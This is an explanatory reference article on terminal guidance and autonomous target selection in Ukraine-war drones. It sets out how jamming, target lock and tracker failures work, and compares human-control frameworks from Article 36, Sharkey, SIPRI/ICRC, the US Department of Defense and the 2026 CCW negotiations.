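# Terminal guidance in Ukraine-war drones and the criteria for human control

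## Why some drones in Ukraine finish an attack without a pilot's signal

Small attack drones have become one of the main weapons of the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A pilot typically steers one by radio, using its camera, and flies it into the target, where it explodes. Both armies jam the radio link, and it often fails in the last seconds before impact, so both sides now fit some drones with terminal guidance, software that steers the last stretch of the attack by itself. A smaller number of newer drones also pick out their own target.

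### How a pilot loses the drone

Most of these weapons are first-person view (FPV) drones, small craft with four propellers that are cheap enough to throw away. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, describes flying them during the six months of 2024 and 2025 he spent on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. The pilot wears goggles and sees only what the drone's forward camera sees. The drone cannot really hover or fly slowly, so the pilot constantly corrects its course. It has no compass or satellite navigation. A navigator, who can usually also see video from other drones tracking the target, talks the pilot in from up to 10 kilometres away.

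A pilot controls a drone over two radio links, one carrying commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. Jammers broadcast powerful noise on the same frequencies so that a receiver can't make out the real signal. Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officials, drone makers and operators for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russian units run large long-range jammers and also place portable ones beside valuable equipment, where each protects a bubble of roughly 200 to 300 metres.

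The small area each jammer covers explains much of when a drone loses its link. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally strong jammer sits on a tank 200 metres ahead of it, the noise reaches the drone 2,500 times stronger than the pilot's command. The video link's receiver is at the pilot's end, far from the tank, but the link can still fail as the drone descends and hills and buildings get between it and the pilot. Link loss is the point at which the pilot can no longer see the video or send commands, and a pilot may lose one before the other.

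Jajcay recorded that enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the team's sorties, unannounced jamming by its own side about 3 percent more, and interference from other drones at least another 3 percent. Only 43 percent of sorties ended with the drone hitting the right target and exploding. These figures come from one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting. When pilots expected to lose the signal near the ground, they sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and let momentum carry it in. So drones were already finishing attacks without a pilot before anyone added software to guide them, but they did it badly, especially against something as small as a doorway.

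Terminal guidance software steers a drone that would otherwise rely on momentum to reach its target after losing the pilot's signal. The pilot finds and marks the target while the video is still clear, ideally before the drone enters the jammer's range, and the software then flies the drone in. This also helps where there is no jamming, because CSIS reports video delays of two or three seconds, which make it hard for a pilot to hit a moving truck. CSIS's interviewees estimated that around 10 to 20 percent of strikes succeed without such software and 70 to 80 percent with it. There seems little doubt that the software raises the success rate, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Some of the interviewees sell the software, and the rate without it depends heavily on the team and on what counts as an attempt; Jajcay's figure is 43 percent.

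Some FPV drones avoid jamming without relying on software by trailing a hair-thin fibre-optic cable. It carries commands and video without radio, so the pilot can see and steer until impact. The cable adds weight and snags on trees, and Jajcay put the price of a drone with 10 kilometres of it at about twice that of a radio model. Even so, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that such drones now make up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one of Ukraine's forces, but the figure is relevant to any argument that jamming leaves armies no choice but to let software guide the last stretch of an attack.

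### Loitering munitions and FPV drones

Two families of weapon use terminal guidance. One is the loitering munition, an expendable aircraft that can wait over an area before diving onto a target. The best-known example in this war is the Russian Lancet. ZALA Aero, a subsidiary of the arms manufacturer Kalashnikov, makes it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*. The export price is about $37,000. Russian crews often pair the Lancet with a reconnaissance drone, which finds a Ukrainian gun for the Lancet to strike and stays to film the result.

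FPV drones are cheap, and many companies make them. Jajcay put the materials for one sortie at about $500. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, sells an add-on terminal guidance module for around $50 to $100, which includes a camera and a small computer board with software. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, reports that more than 500 Ukrainian companies were together building 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025.

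FPV drones are also used far more often than the Lancet. *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* (Defensemirror.com bureau, 2025) gives the Lancet's total as of November 2025, after three years of heavy use. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) estimates that Ukrainian FPV drones strike 30,000 to 45,000 targets a month. At that rate, FPV pilots hit as many targets in three or four days as there are recorded uses of the Lancet. However, most of those FPV drones had no terminal guidance. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 "AI-enhanced" drones in 2024, when its industry made nearly 2 million drones of all kinds.

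Loitering munitions may not stay scarce. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that Ukrainian forces used more than 10,000 Hornets, from the company Perennial Autonomy, in three months of 2026. The Hornet flies more than 200 kilometres, and its optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

### Holding, suggesting and picking

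Journalists and manufacturers use "AI drone" for software that does quite different jobs. Much of the confusion about these weapons starts there.

The most common function of guidance software at the front is target lock, which tracks a target that a person has marked. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew the drone by hand, chose an old car moving along a dirt road, and saw a red flash on the monitor that meant the software had locked on. The pilot then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The company's software takes over for about the last 500 metres.

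Software can also suggest targets. A detector (software trained to find and label types of object) marks possible targets, and a person decides what to do about them. The German firm Quantum Systems, which supplies Ukraine with the Vector reconnaissance drone, told CSIS that it was developing recognition software for the drone while keeping final decisions with human operators. The Vector carries no warhead, so if its operators want to strike what it has found, they pass the position to the crew of another drone.

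Other software picks the target itself. Someone sends the drone to a place, where the software chooses what to hit from the types of object its makers trained it to recognise. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, notes that until 2026 both armies had used machine vision at scale only to stay locked on targets that an operator had already chosen. Both are now testing drones that choose their own targets, and Ukrainian investigators believe one such Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

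A single setting can determine whether a drone's software suggests a target or picks one. A detector that boxes a truck on the screen and waits for a person to agree is only suggesting a target. Without that wait, the software picks the target itself, though the drone may look the same from the outside. The Ukrainian company ZIR sells a module that recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, among other things, and locks onto them from a kilometre away. The module's presence on a drone does not show whether a person or the software chose the target in a given attack.

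Legal definitions only partly settle which drones count as autonomous. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that picks targets itself plainly fits this definition, while software that suggests targets does not, as long as a person has to agree. Target lock is harder to classify because a person chooses the target and software does everything after that. Ukraine had no legal definition at the time of CSIS's research, and its soldiers often said "autonomous" when they meant only "unmanned".

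### What there is to measure

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, not only machines, make informed and accountable decisions about each use of force. Few people in the industry object to it when it is stated this way. The head of testing at The Fourth Law told NPR that humans select the target, but that can be true of very different attacks. It applies both to a pilot who has watched a tank for a minute in clear weather and locks on at 300 metres, and to one who marks a dark smudge a kilometre away because the video is about to cut out. Military lawyers, diplomats who negotiate limits on such weapons, and commanders who have to answer for a strike all need a way to tell these cases apart. A framework serves this purpose by setting out published criteria for judging whether a weapon, as used, is under enough human control.

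*Doctrine vs Reality*, published on The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that every soldier with a controller now has targeting authority in practice, and that training and doctrine have not caught up. In some Ukrainian units, a reconnaissance operator finds the target, a duty officer approves the attack, and a separate FPV pilot carries it out. Terminal guidance lets more soldiers carry out attacks, because they can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS.

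Much of the thinking about human control developed around older weapons with automatic functions, such as Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radar signals, and Phalanx, the gun that US warships use against incoming missiles. A government buys such a weapon as a finished product, with a test record and a manual, and changes it slowly, so a legal review from its first year still mostly applies in its fifth.

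For an FPV drone with a guidance module, one company builds the airframe, another writes the guidance software, and a technician joins the two and adjusts them by hand. Jajcay describes single units that get drones from numerous suppliers, each with its own way of building them, and crews that fix some faults with software updates in the field. Developers retrain their detectors on new footage because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. One of Molloy's interviewees said that changes come weekly. It therefore makes sense to judge only a specific configuration, meaning a particular airframe with a particular module, software version and operating mode. Two drones that look identical may have different configurations, and an update can change a drone's configuration.

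The Lancet is a factory product from a single maker, but its design keeps changing. In 2026 a Kalashnikov representative told Janes that the company now offered thermal imaging on the export version, and AI-based detection and tracking on the reconnaissance drone that flies with it.

### From 2022 to 2026

- 2022: Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers adapt racing drones to carry explosives, and the first FPV attacks follow. Russian forces begin using the Lancet heavily in the autumn, by the account in Kyiv Post's *What is the Lancet?*
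- 2023: The Lancet becomes a routine threat to artillery. In June, near Avdiivka, one chases a Ukrainian rocket launcher that has just fired, and narrowly misses it after the crew has run for cover.
- 2024: In March a Ukrainian radio specialist, Serhiy Beskrestnov, documents Russian FPV drones on fibre-optic cable, and Ukrainians field their own a week later. Ukraine starts buying AI-enhanced drones in the thousands. In December its forces attack near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steer all of the machines remotely.
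- 2025: Ukrainian forces use more than 200,000 FPV drones in an average month, against about 10,000 a month the year before.
- 2026: Russia begins testing drones that pick their own targets over Zaporizhzhia in May, according to Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine runs tests of its own in occupied Crimea. By September Ukraine has used its 10,000 Hornets.

In four years, software that guides a drone through the last 500 metres has gone from absent to common, and in a few drones it now also chooses the target. How much control do people keep over such a weapon when the published criteria are applied one at a time? And can criteria developed around Harpy and Phalanx be used at all to assess a $100 module whose software may be different next month?

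## What human control frameworks ask of a weapon

Campaigners, lawyers, diplomats and defence officials have spent more than a decade trying to define how much control people should keep over a weapon that can find and strike targets by itself. Their frameworks agree on much, though none binds every state. Some focus on the moment when someone chooses a target, and others on where the weapon can go and for how long. The same drone can therefore do well under one framework and badly under another.

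### Four elements and five levels

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against weapons it considers unacceptable, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 (Bode and Watts, *Meaning-less Human Control*, 2021). The British government was then promising that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted to know what sort of control that meant. The question mattered because someone who presses a button every time a light comes on is, in some sense, controlling a weapon.

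Heather Roff and Richard Moyes gave the phrase more content in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They reasoned from two premises. Almost everyone rejects a machine that applies force with no human control at all. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, doesn't have control in any sense that matters. Roff and Moyes concluded that control has four elements:

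- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context of use
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- accountability to a certain standard

Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over each individual attack. Otherwise a commander could approve a month of strikes at once and claim to have controlled all of them. But Roff and Moyes set no thresholds for their elements of control, so the elements can't settle close cases. Two assessors could agree on every fact of a drone strike and still disagree about whether the pilot's information was accurate enough.

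Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, proposed something closer to a scale. Sharkey's chapter "Staying in the Loop" (2016) distinguishes five levels of control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
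5. Software selects a target and attacks it with no human involvement.

Sharkey's standard was Level 1, which requires that the person know what is happening around the target at the time of the attack, have time to think about whether the attack is necessary and whom else it might hurt, and be able to call it off quickly. Level 2 could be acceptable under the same conditions. Sharkey rejected Level 3, even though nothing happens without a human decision, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Level 4 is worse, because an operator who is distracted or unsure for a few seconds has in effect agreed to the attack.

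Sharkey's levels describe only how people and software divide the choice of target. Level 5 therefore includes both a weapon that can fire by itself for ten seconds over open sea and one that can search for and attack targets over a city for an hour.

### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

Someone who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't know precisely what it will strike, or when, or where. In a joint report in 2020, Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) looked for ways to keep this uncertainty small and sorted them into three kinds of measure.

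One way to keep a weapon under human control is to limit its parameters of use: the types of target it may attack, how long it operates, how far it can travel, and whether it shuts itself down if something goes wrong. Another is to control the environment, by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping them away with warnings and barriers. The last is human-machine interaction, which means people supervise the weapon while it operates and can step in.

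These measures can partly substitute for one another. If jamming makes supervision impossible, a user can still restrict the weapon to a small area with no civilians in it. This makes the SIPRI and ICRC scheme more useful than Sharkey's levels for assessing drones that lose their link to the pilot, since some of its measures still apply.

The ICRC went further in 2021 and proposed rules. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects a user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to ban those that target people. For all others it wanted four kinds of limit:

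- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
- on duration, geographical scope and scale of use
- on the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians
- on human-machine interaction, so that people can supervise, intervene in time and switch the weapon off

"Military by nature" is a legal term for objects such as tanks, warships and military radars, which armies can lawfully attack because of what they are. Other objects become lawful targets only through what someone does with them. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, then returns to carrying passengers. A sensor that recognises buses can't distinguish between these uses. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets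 people wouldn't pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

### The American directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, binds only American forces, but it is the best-known set of rules that an army has to follow. It chiefly requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

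The directive doesn't specify what level of human judgment is appropriate, and American officials have long said that it depends on the weapon and the circumstances. They also prefer the term "judgment" to "control". A commander can exercise judgment in deciding to launch a weapon, choosing its settings or writing the rules for its use, so the requirement can be met without anyone touching the controls later. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves to the operator.

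The directive requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. Weapons that only pursue targets an operator has selected generally count as semi-autonomous and don't need this approval.

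### What older weapons let these authors assume

The standard examples in this literature, Harpy and air defence systems such as Phalanx and the American Patriot missile battery, were already decades old when the debate began. Bode and Watts cite a SIPRI count of at least 89 armed forces with air defence systems, and they catalogued 28 such systems themselves. Building on the SIPRI and ICRC report, they divided control into three dimensions: technological (what the weapon's design allows), situational (where, when and against what people use it) and decision-making (what people understand and can do at the moment of use).

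They considered the last of these decisive and set three conditions for it. Operators need to understand how the weapon makes its targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around the target, and be able to question the machine's choice despite the temptation to trust it. It must also be possible to abort the attack.

Bode and Watts drew the conditions from failures, including three airliners shot down by air defence crews and several Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft. In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. A British inquiry found that the battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Although a person approved the attack, it was not under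 human control by Bode and Watts's conditions.

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, examined 24 types of loitering munition. Manufacturers advertise most of them, unlike Harpy, as needing a person's authorisation for each strike. Harpy itself is a less clear case than its reputation suggests, because it is uncertain whether any army has used it in autonomous mode. Bode and Watts nevertheless warned that longer range and flight times, along with sensor-based targeting, appeared to make some of these weapons less predictable, which could leave human control more nominal than meaningful.

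Bode and Watts asked states to keep direct human assessment of each target in real time, to limit where and for how long such weapons operate, and to keep machine learning out of their targeting functions. In 2023 the last demand would have affected few weapons in service. Of the 24 weapons they studied, Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two, the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Read literally, the demand would now rule out every cheap drone module that contains a trained detector.

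Their demand shows how much a framework depends on the weapons it was written for. Four assumptions could be taken for granted with older systems, so the frameworks rarely state them as criteria.

Roff and Moyes wanted transparent technology, and they could assume that the weapon had a known manufacturer able to explain it. A government that buys Harpy, for example, can ask its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, how the weapon picks out a radar.

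Testing is informative only if the design is stable, so that the weapon in use matches the tested one in every way that affects the result. The American directive has rules on retesting modified weapons, but its two senior reviews suit a programme that takes years to reach the field.

A target profile is the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as representing a target. Harpy's is the signal of a military radar, and Phalanx's is a small object approaching the ship at high speed. Both profiles are narrow, and few civilian objects match them. A camera-based profile for "truck", however, matches farmers' trucks as well as military ones. The ICRC's preference for targets that are military by nature is easiest to follow with profiles like Harpy's.

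Trained crews operate Phalanx and Patriot within a chain of command. A warship with Phalanx, for example, has a captain and written procedures that the crew has rehearsed. The American directive treats this arrangement as safe, exempting from senior review supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack. Phalanx and Patriot fit that description well.

The Tornado case shows that these assumptions could fail even for the weapons that inspired them. The Patriot had a well-known maker and a trained crew, but its profile for an anti-radar missile still matched a jet. Anyone who applies the frameworks to an FPV drone with a bought-in module therefore has to check these assumptions.

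### The UN text of September 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. In 2023 its members told a Group of Governmental Experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a draft and kept revising it. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

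Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, notes that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. Sari sees a possible problem with this, because it may be impossible to tell in advance which parts of a network of sensors and weapons belong to the system. For an FPV drone that a technician has assembled from several companies' parts, the adopted wording has the advantage that the parts count as one weapon.

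Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair put a reading of it on record, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Under that reading, the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. This includes any weapon with a latent capability, meaning a function that its users may never switch on. Attacks are exempt if the people who plan or carry them out determine the timing and the specific target or group of targets. The chair explained that those people must have identified the group themselves, for example as a particular formation. A category such as "tanks", within which the software decides what to hit, doesn't qualify.

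The wording on control changed more than once. The December 2025 draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the chair had just moved this phrase from the part that restates existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. By the night of adoption, Turkey's delegate was referring to "control and human judgment". A week later, In den Bosch presented the result to member states as a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

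The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) gives the fullest account of what this requirement involves. States should:

- operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command and control
- put appropriate limits on the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the geographical area
- make it possible, as far as feasible, to stop or disable the weapon
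- guard against biased data and AI models, and against automation bias

The report also says that responsibility can't pass to a machine. Most of this is already in the 2020 SIPRI and ICRC report. But the words "as far as feasible" matter a great deal for terminal guidance. Armies install the software because they expect to lose the link to the drone, and a state could argue that stopping it after that point was never feasible.

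The ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but objected that it did not ban weapons that target people and that the chair had removed an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature. It was less happy with the adopted report. 日本時事新聞 quotes its complaint that the group had only confirmed general principles of existing law, and that a ban on unpredictable weapons had been removed despite wide support. Austria's delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and fundamental last-minute changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) is milder, finding the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

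Governments that accepted the text don't all read it the same way. Turkey stated for the record that the text creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also holds that the text allows autonomous functions within mission parameters a person has authorised beforehand. Russia's delegate agreed that human control is important but said each state should decide its forms and methods. Under Russia's reading, outsiders can't use the text as a standard for judging a Russian drone.

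### The Review Conference of November 2026

At their five-yearly conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026, the CCW's members formally endorsed the group's elements. They had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the week. The United States had argued for a non-binding document, because states could put it into effect at once and revise it as technology changes. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted a new protocol within a year.

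The CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), delegates spent the last night considering a proposal that, at about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

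The mandate states adopted is therefore to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The UN's disarmament office has posted the final document, and 日本時事新聞 describes its terms. The expert group is to specify how the existing law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, propose measures that help states follow it, and consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will meet for ten days a year, beginning on 1 March 2027, and report to the CCW's members in 2028. In its report, the group must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

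This goes a step beyond the 2023 mandate, which only allowed the group to formulate elements. But Russia and the United States can each still block a binding result. On 29 October, both had voted against a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called on the CCW's members to move on to negotiations. It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions.

### Six questions

For at least two more years, anyone who assesses a drone from this war will have to choose which criteria to use. The six questions in the table are this reference's own summary of the frameworks, and no state or organisation has adopted them. They have to be answered separately for each configuration and kind of attack, because the same drone can get different answers on a clear day with a good link and on a foggy day with a jammer ahead.

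| Question | Frameworks with a matching criterion |
|---|---|
| Who fixes the target? | Sharkey's levels; Bode and Watts (2023) on assessing each target; the exception in the UN text |
| What does that person know? | Roff and Moyes; Sharkey's conditions; Bode and Watts (2021) |
| What limits apply to target type, area and time? | SIPRI and ICRC; ICRC 2021; Bode and Watts (2023); the UN text; the US directive, for area and time |
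| Can anyone intervene? | Roff and Moyes; Sharkey's conditions; SIPRI and ICRC; ICRC 2021; the UN text, as far as feasible |
| How predictable is the weapon? | Roff and Moyes; ICRC 2021; the US directive, through testing |
| Is there a record that would let others hold someone to account? | Roff and Moyes, on accountability; the UN text, on responsibility |

The frameworks disagree most about who chooses the target. Sharkey would require at least that a person choose it with full knowledge of the scene, and in 2023 Bode and Watts took much the same position. The American directive permits software to select targets, as long as people have exercised appropriate judgement at some stage. The UN text covers weapons that select their own targets and requires them to meet its conditions, but doesn't forbid them.

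The frameworks differ on when a person must know the situation. Sharkey wanted the person to know it at the moment of attack and to notice changes since the planning. Under the American approach, a commander's knowledge at launch may be enough. The two standards are nearly the same for a drone that flies its last 500 metres in a few seconds, but not for a loitering munition that searches for half an hour.

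Limits on area and time are uncontroversial in principle, though nobody has proposed specific figures in metres or minutes. Governments and the ICRC disagree about target type. The ICRC would exclude all people and most civilian-looking objects as targets. The UN text does not ban targeting people, and it no longer limits targets to objects that are military by nature.

The frameworks differ on what should happen when human intervention becomes impossible. Roff and Moyes treat the potential for timely intervention as part of control, so a weapon that can't be recalled lacks something essential. In the SIPRI and ICRC scheme, tighter limits elsewhere can partly compensate. The American directive allows the weapon to end the engagement by itself when it can't carry out its commander's intentions, but this is useful only if its software can recognise when that is the case.

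Predictability matters in all the frameworks, but they assess it differently. The ICRC would judge a weapon by whether its user can understand and predict its effects in the place where it is used. The American directive relies on trials before fielding. Bode and Watts would exclude machine learning from targeting regardless of trial results, because they think it may make targeting decisions less predictable and harder to explain.

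The question about a record has the least support in the frameworks. Everyone agrees that people remain responsible for what a weapon does, and the July draft of the UN text called for traceability, which the ICRC welcomed. But the frameworks specify little about what evidence must survive an attack. Investigators could ask the crew of a Patriot battery what they saw and compare the answers with the battery's data. An FPV drone destroys its computer when it hits the target, and after link loss there may be no video of the last seconds, so the question about a record should be asked separately.

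## What the software does after a target lock

An attack with target lock involves several decisions besides the pilot's choice of target, and the software makes some of them. The software can also lose the target during the attack, perhaps after the link is lost and the pilot can no longer correct it.

### One attack from launch to impact

Drone manufacturers called VGI-9 one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. According to CSIS, someone has to enter a PIN code before each mission to activate its targeting function. The crew therefore decides whether the drone will have target lock on that flight, and Russian soldiers who capture the drone can't use the function without the code.

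The pilot flies the drone by hand to the area where the team expects to find a target. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot can turn on a cruise mode, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The drone has no target at this stage, and the pilot still has to find one once the video returns.

Finding the target is hard because FPV cameras have a wide view, often more than 100 degrees across. A truck seven metres long and 500 metres away takes up less than one degree of that, or under a hundredth of the picture's width. VGI-9 shows an enlarged view in a corner of the screen, but enlarging can't add detail that the camera didn't record. With help from the navigator, the pilot decides that the shape is a Russian truck and worth attacking.

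The pilot then marks the target. In the version that The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the truck. The pilot only points at the target, and the software works out its edges. This rarely matters when a truck is alone on a road, but if two vehicles are parked side by side, the edges determine what the drone will follow, so the pilot needs to check that the square is around the right one.

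After the lock, one algorithm follows the truck through the video while another flies the drone, so the software sets the route and the angle of approach. The pilot can still intervene while the link lasts. VGI-9 accepts small corrections, which pilots use to aim at the thinner armour on a tank. At a test near Kyiv that the news site WhoWhatWhy attended, the drone locked onto an old Lada and dived at it by itself. The operator took back control and aborted just before impact.

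In combat, the link often fails before that point, at a moment nobody on the team chooses. The last human decision is then the one the pilot made before losing the picture. The software keeps steering as before, but the pilot can no longer see whether the lock is still on the truck, and can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside it.

How long the drone then flies alone depends on its speed and its distance from the target. The newsletter ukrainesarmsmonitor gives a top speed of 80 kilometres an hour for The Fourth Law's own FPV drone, the Lupynis-10. At that speed, the drone covers 100 metres in 4.5 seconds, 500 metres in about 23 seconds and a kilometre in 45 seconds. In 23 seconds, a person can walk about 30 metres and a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel about 250 metres.

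If all goes well, the drone hits the truck, but not necessarily at a particular point. Drone operators told CSIS that they expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", so the drone will probably hit a tank but may not hit its weakest part. Once the link is lost, the crew learns the result only if another drone is watching.

Software can also control when a drone releases its weapon. In 2025, The Fourth Law launched a second module, TFL-2, for drones that drop bombs and come back. The operator designates the target and activates the attack. The software then follows the target, works out the release point from the drone's speed, its height and the wind, and drops the bomb. Afterwards it flies the drone clear and returns control to the operator.

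### Trackers and detectors

A tracker follows a marked patch of the image from frame to frame. When the pilot marks a truck, the tracker stores what that patch looks like. In each new frame, it searches near the last position for the best match and treats that area as the target. The truck grows on the screen as the drone approaches, and it turns and passes through light and shade, so the tracker has to keep updating its stored picture. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this tracking to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years.

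A tracker contains no information about what the patch shows. It would follow a bush or an ambulance just as well as a tank.

A detector, by contrast, learns to recognise types of object from labelled pictures. It then draws a box around each object it finds and labels it "tank" or "truck". The Fourth Law's head of testing told NPR that the company's software had learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

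A detector has no information about individual objects. It gives two trucks of the same model the same label, which doesn't show which one the pilot marked, who is driving or what is in the back. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on the cheap cameras of this war can tell a tank from a person, "but not more than that". The problem of telling a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, is still unsolved.

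Some modules combine a tracker with a neural network. In The Fourth Law's system, the tracker follows the object the pilot marked while the network keeps updating the object's outline. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the company's founder, told the Kyiv Independent that one of the biggest improvements was recognising a target as it passes through shadows or tree cover, where a lock on a set of pixels tends to fail.

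If a drone has only a tracker, the choice of target depends entirely on the pilot's judgement. The drone can't catch the error if the pilot mistakes a tractor for a gun, but it can't look for a different target either. Adding a detector makes the lock harder to break, and designers could use it to reject a target of the wrong type. But it also lets the software find a replacement when it loses the original object. A lock that survives shadows and trees may therefore be less closely tied to the pilot's choice than a simpler one that breaks.

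### How a lock fails

The simplest failure happens when something hides the object. If a truck drives under trees or into smoke, for example, the tracker has nothing left to match. The software may estimate where the truck will reappear by assuming it keeps moving as before, but the estimate will be wrong if the driver stops under the trees. A simple tracker may instead settle on whatever is now in that part of the picture, such as the trees.

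Drift is more gradual. Each time a tracker updates its stored picture of the target, a little of the background can get in, and these errors add up. After a few seconds the lock may be partly on the truck and partly on the wall behind it, and then only on the wall. The software can't correct this, because what it is tracking still matches the stored picture. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes a Lancet video, published in January 2024, in which the weapon locked onto an armoured vehicle and then struck a pile of debris. Drift is one possible explanation for that miss.

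A lock can also jump to a similar object. In a convoy, one truck may pass in front of another just as the drone turns, and the unmarked truck may then match the stored picture better than the marked one. A detector doesn't necessarily prevent this, because it gives both trucks the same label. The drone may then hit a vehicle the pilot never marked, which raises the question of whether the software has selected a target.

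Fast objects are harder to track because they move further between frames and can leave the camera's view. The angle also matters. A drone chasing a truck from behind closes the gap slowly and has time to correct its course, but if the truck crosses the drone's path, the software has to keep turning the drone to follow it. VGI-9 can reportedly hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour and ZIR's module at up to 64. Those figures are for good conditions, and soldiers report problems with vehicles that bounce and change direction on rough ground.

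Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that trees can confuse detection software and that it can mistake puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles. If the software only suggests targets, a pilot who sees a box around a puddle can ignore it. After link loss, the same error could send the drone into the puddle or a person standing next to it.

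When a drone loses its target, its response depends on how its makers set it up. It may continue towards the target's last known position, hold its heading, search for the target again, or alert the pilot and return control. The last option is best for human control, but it works only while the pilot still has a link to the drone. If the link is also lost, the drone will still come down somewhere with its explosive on board.

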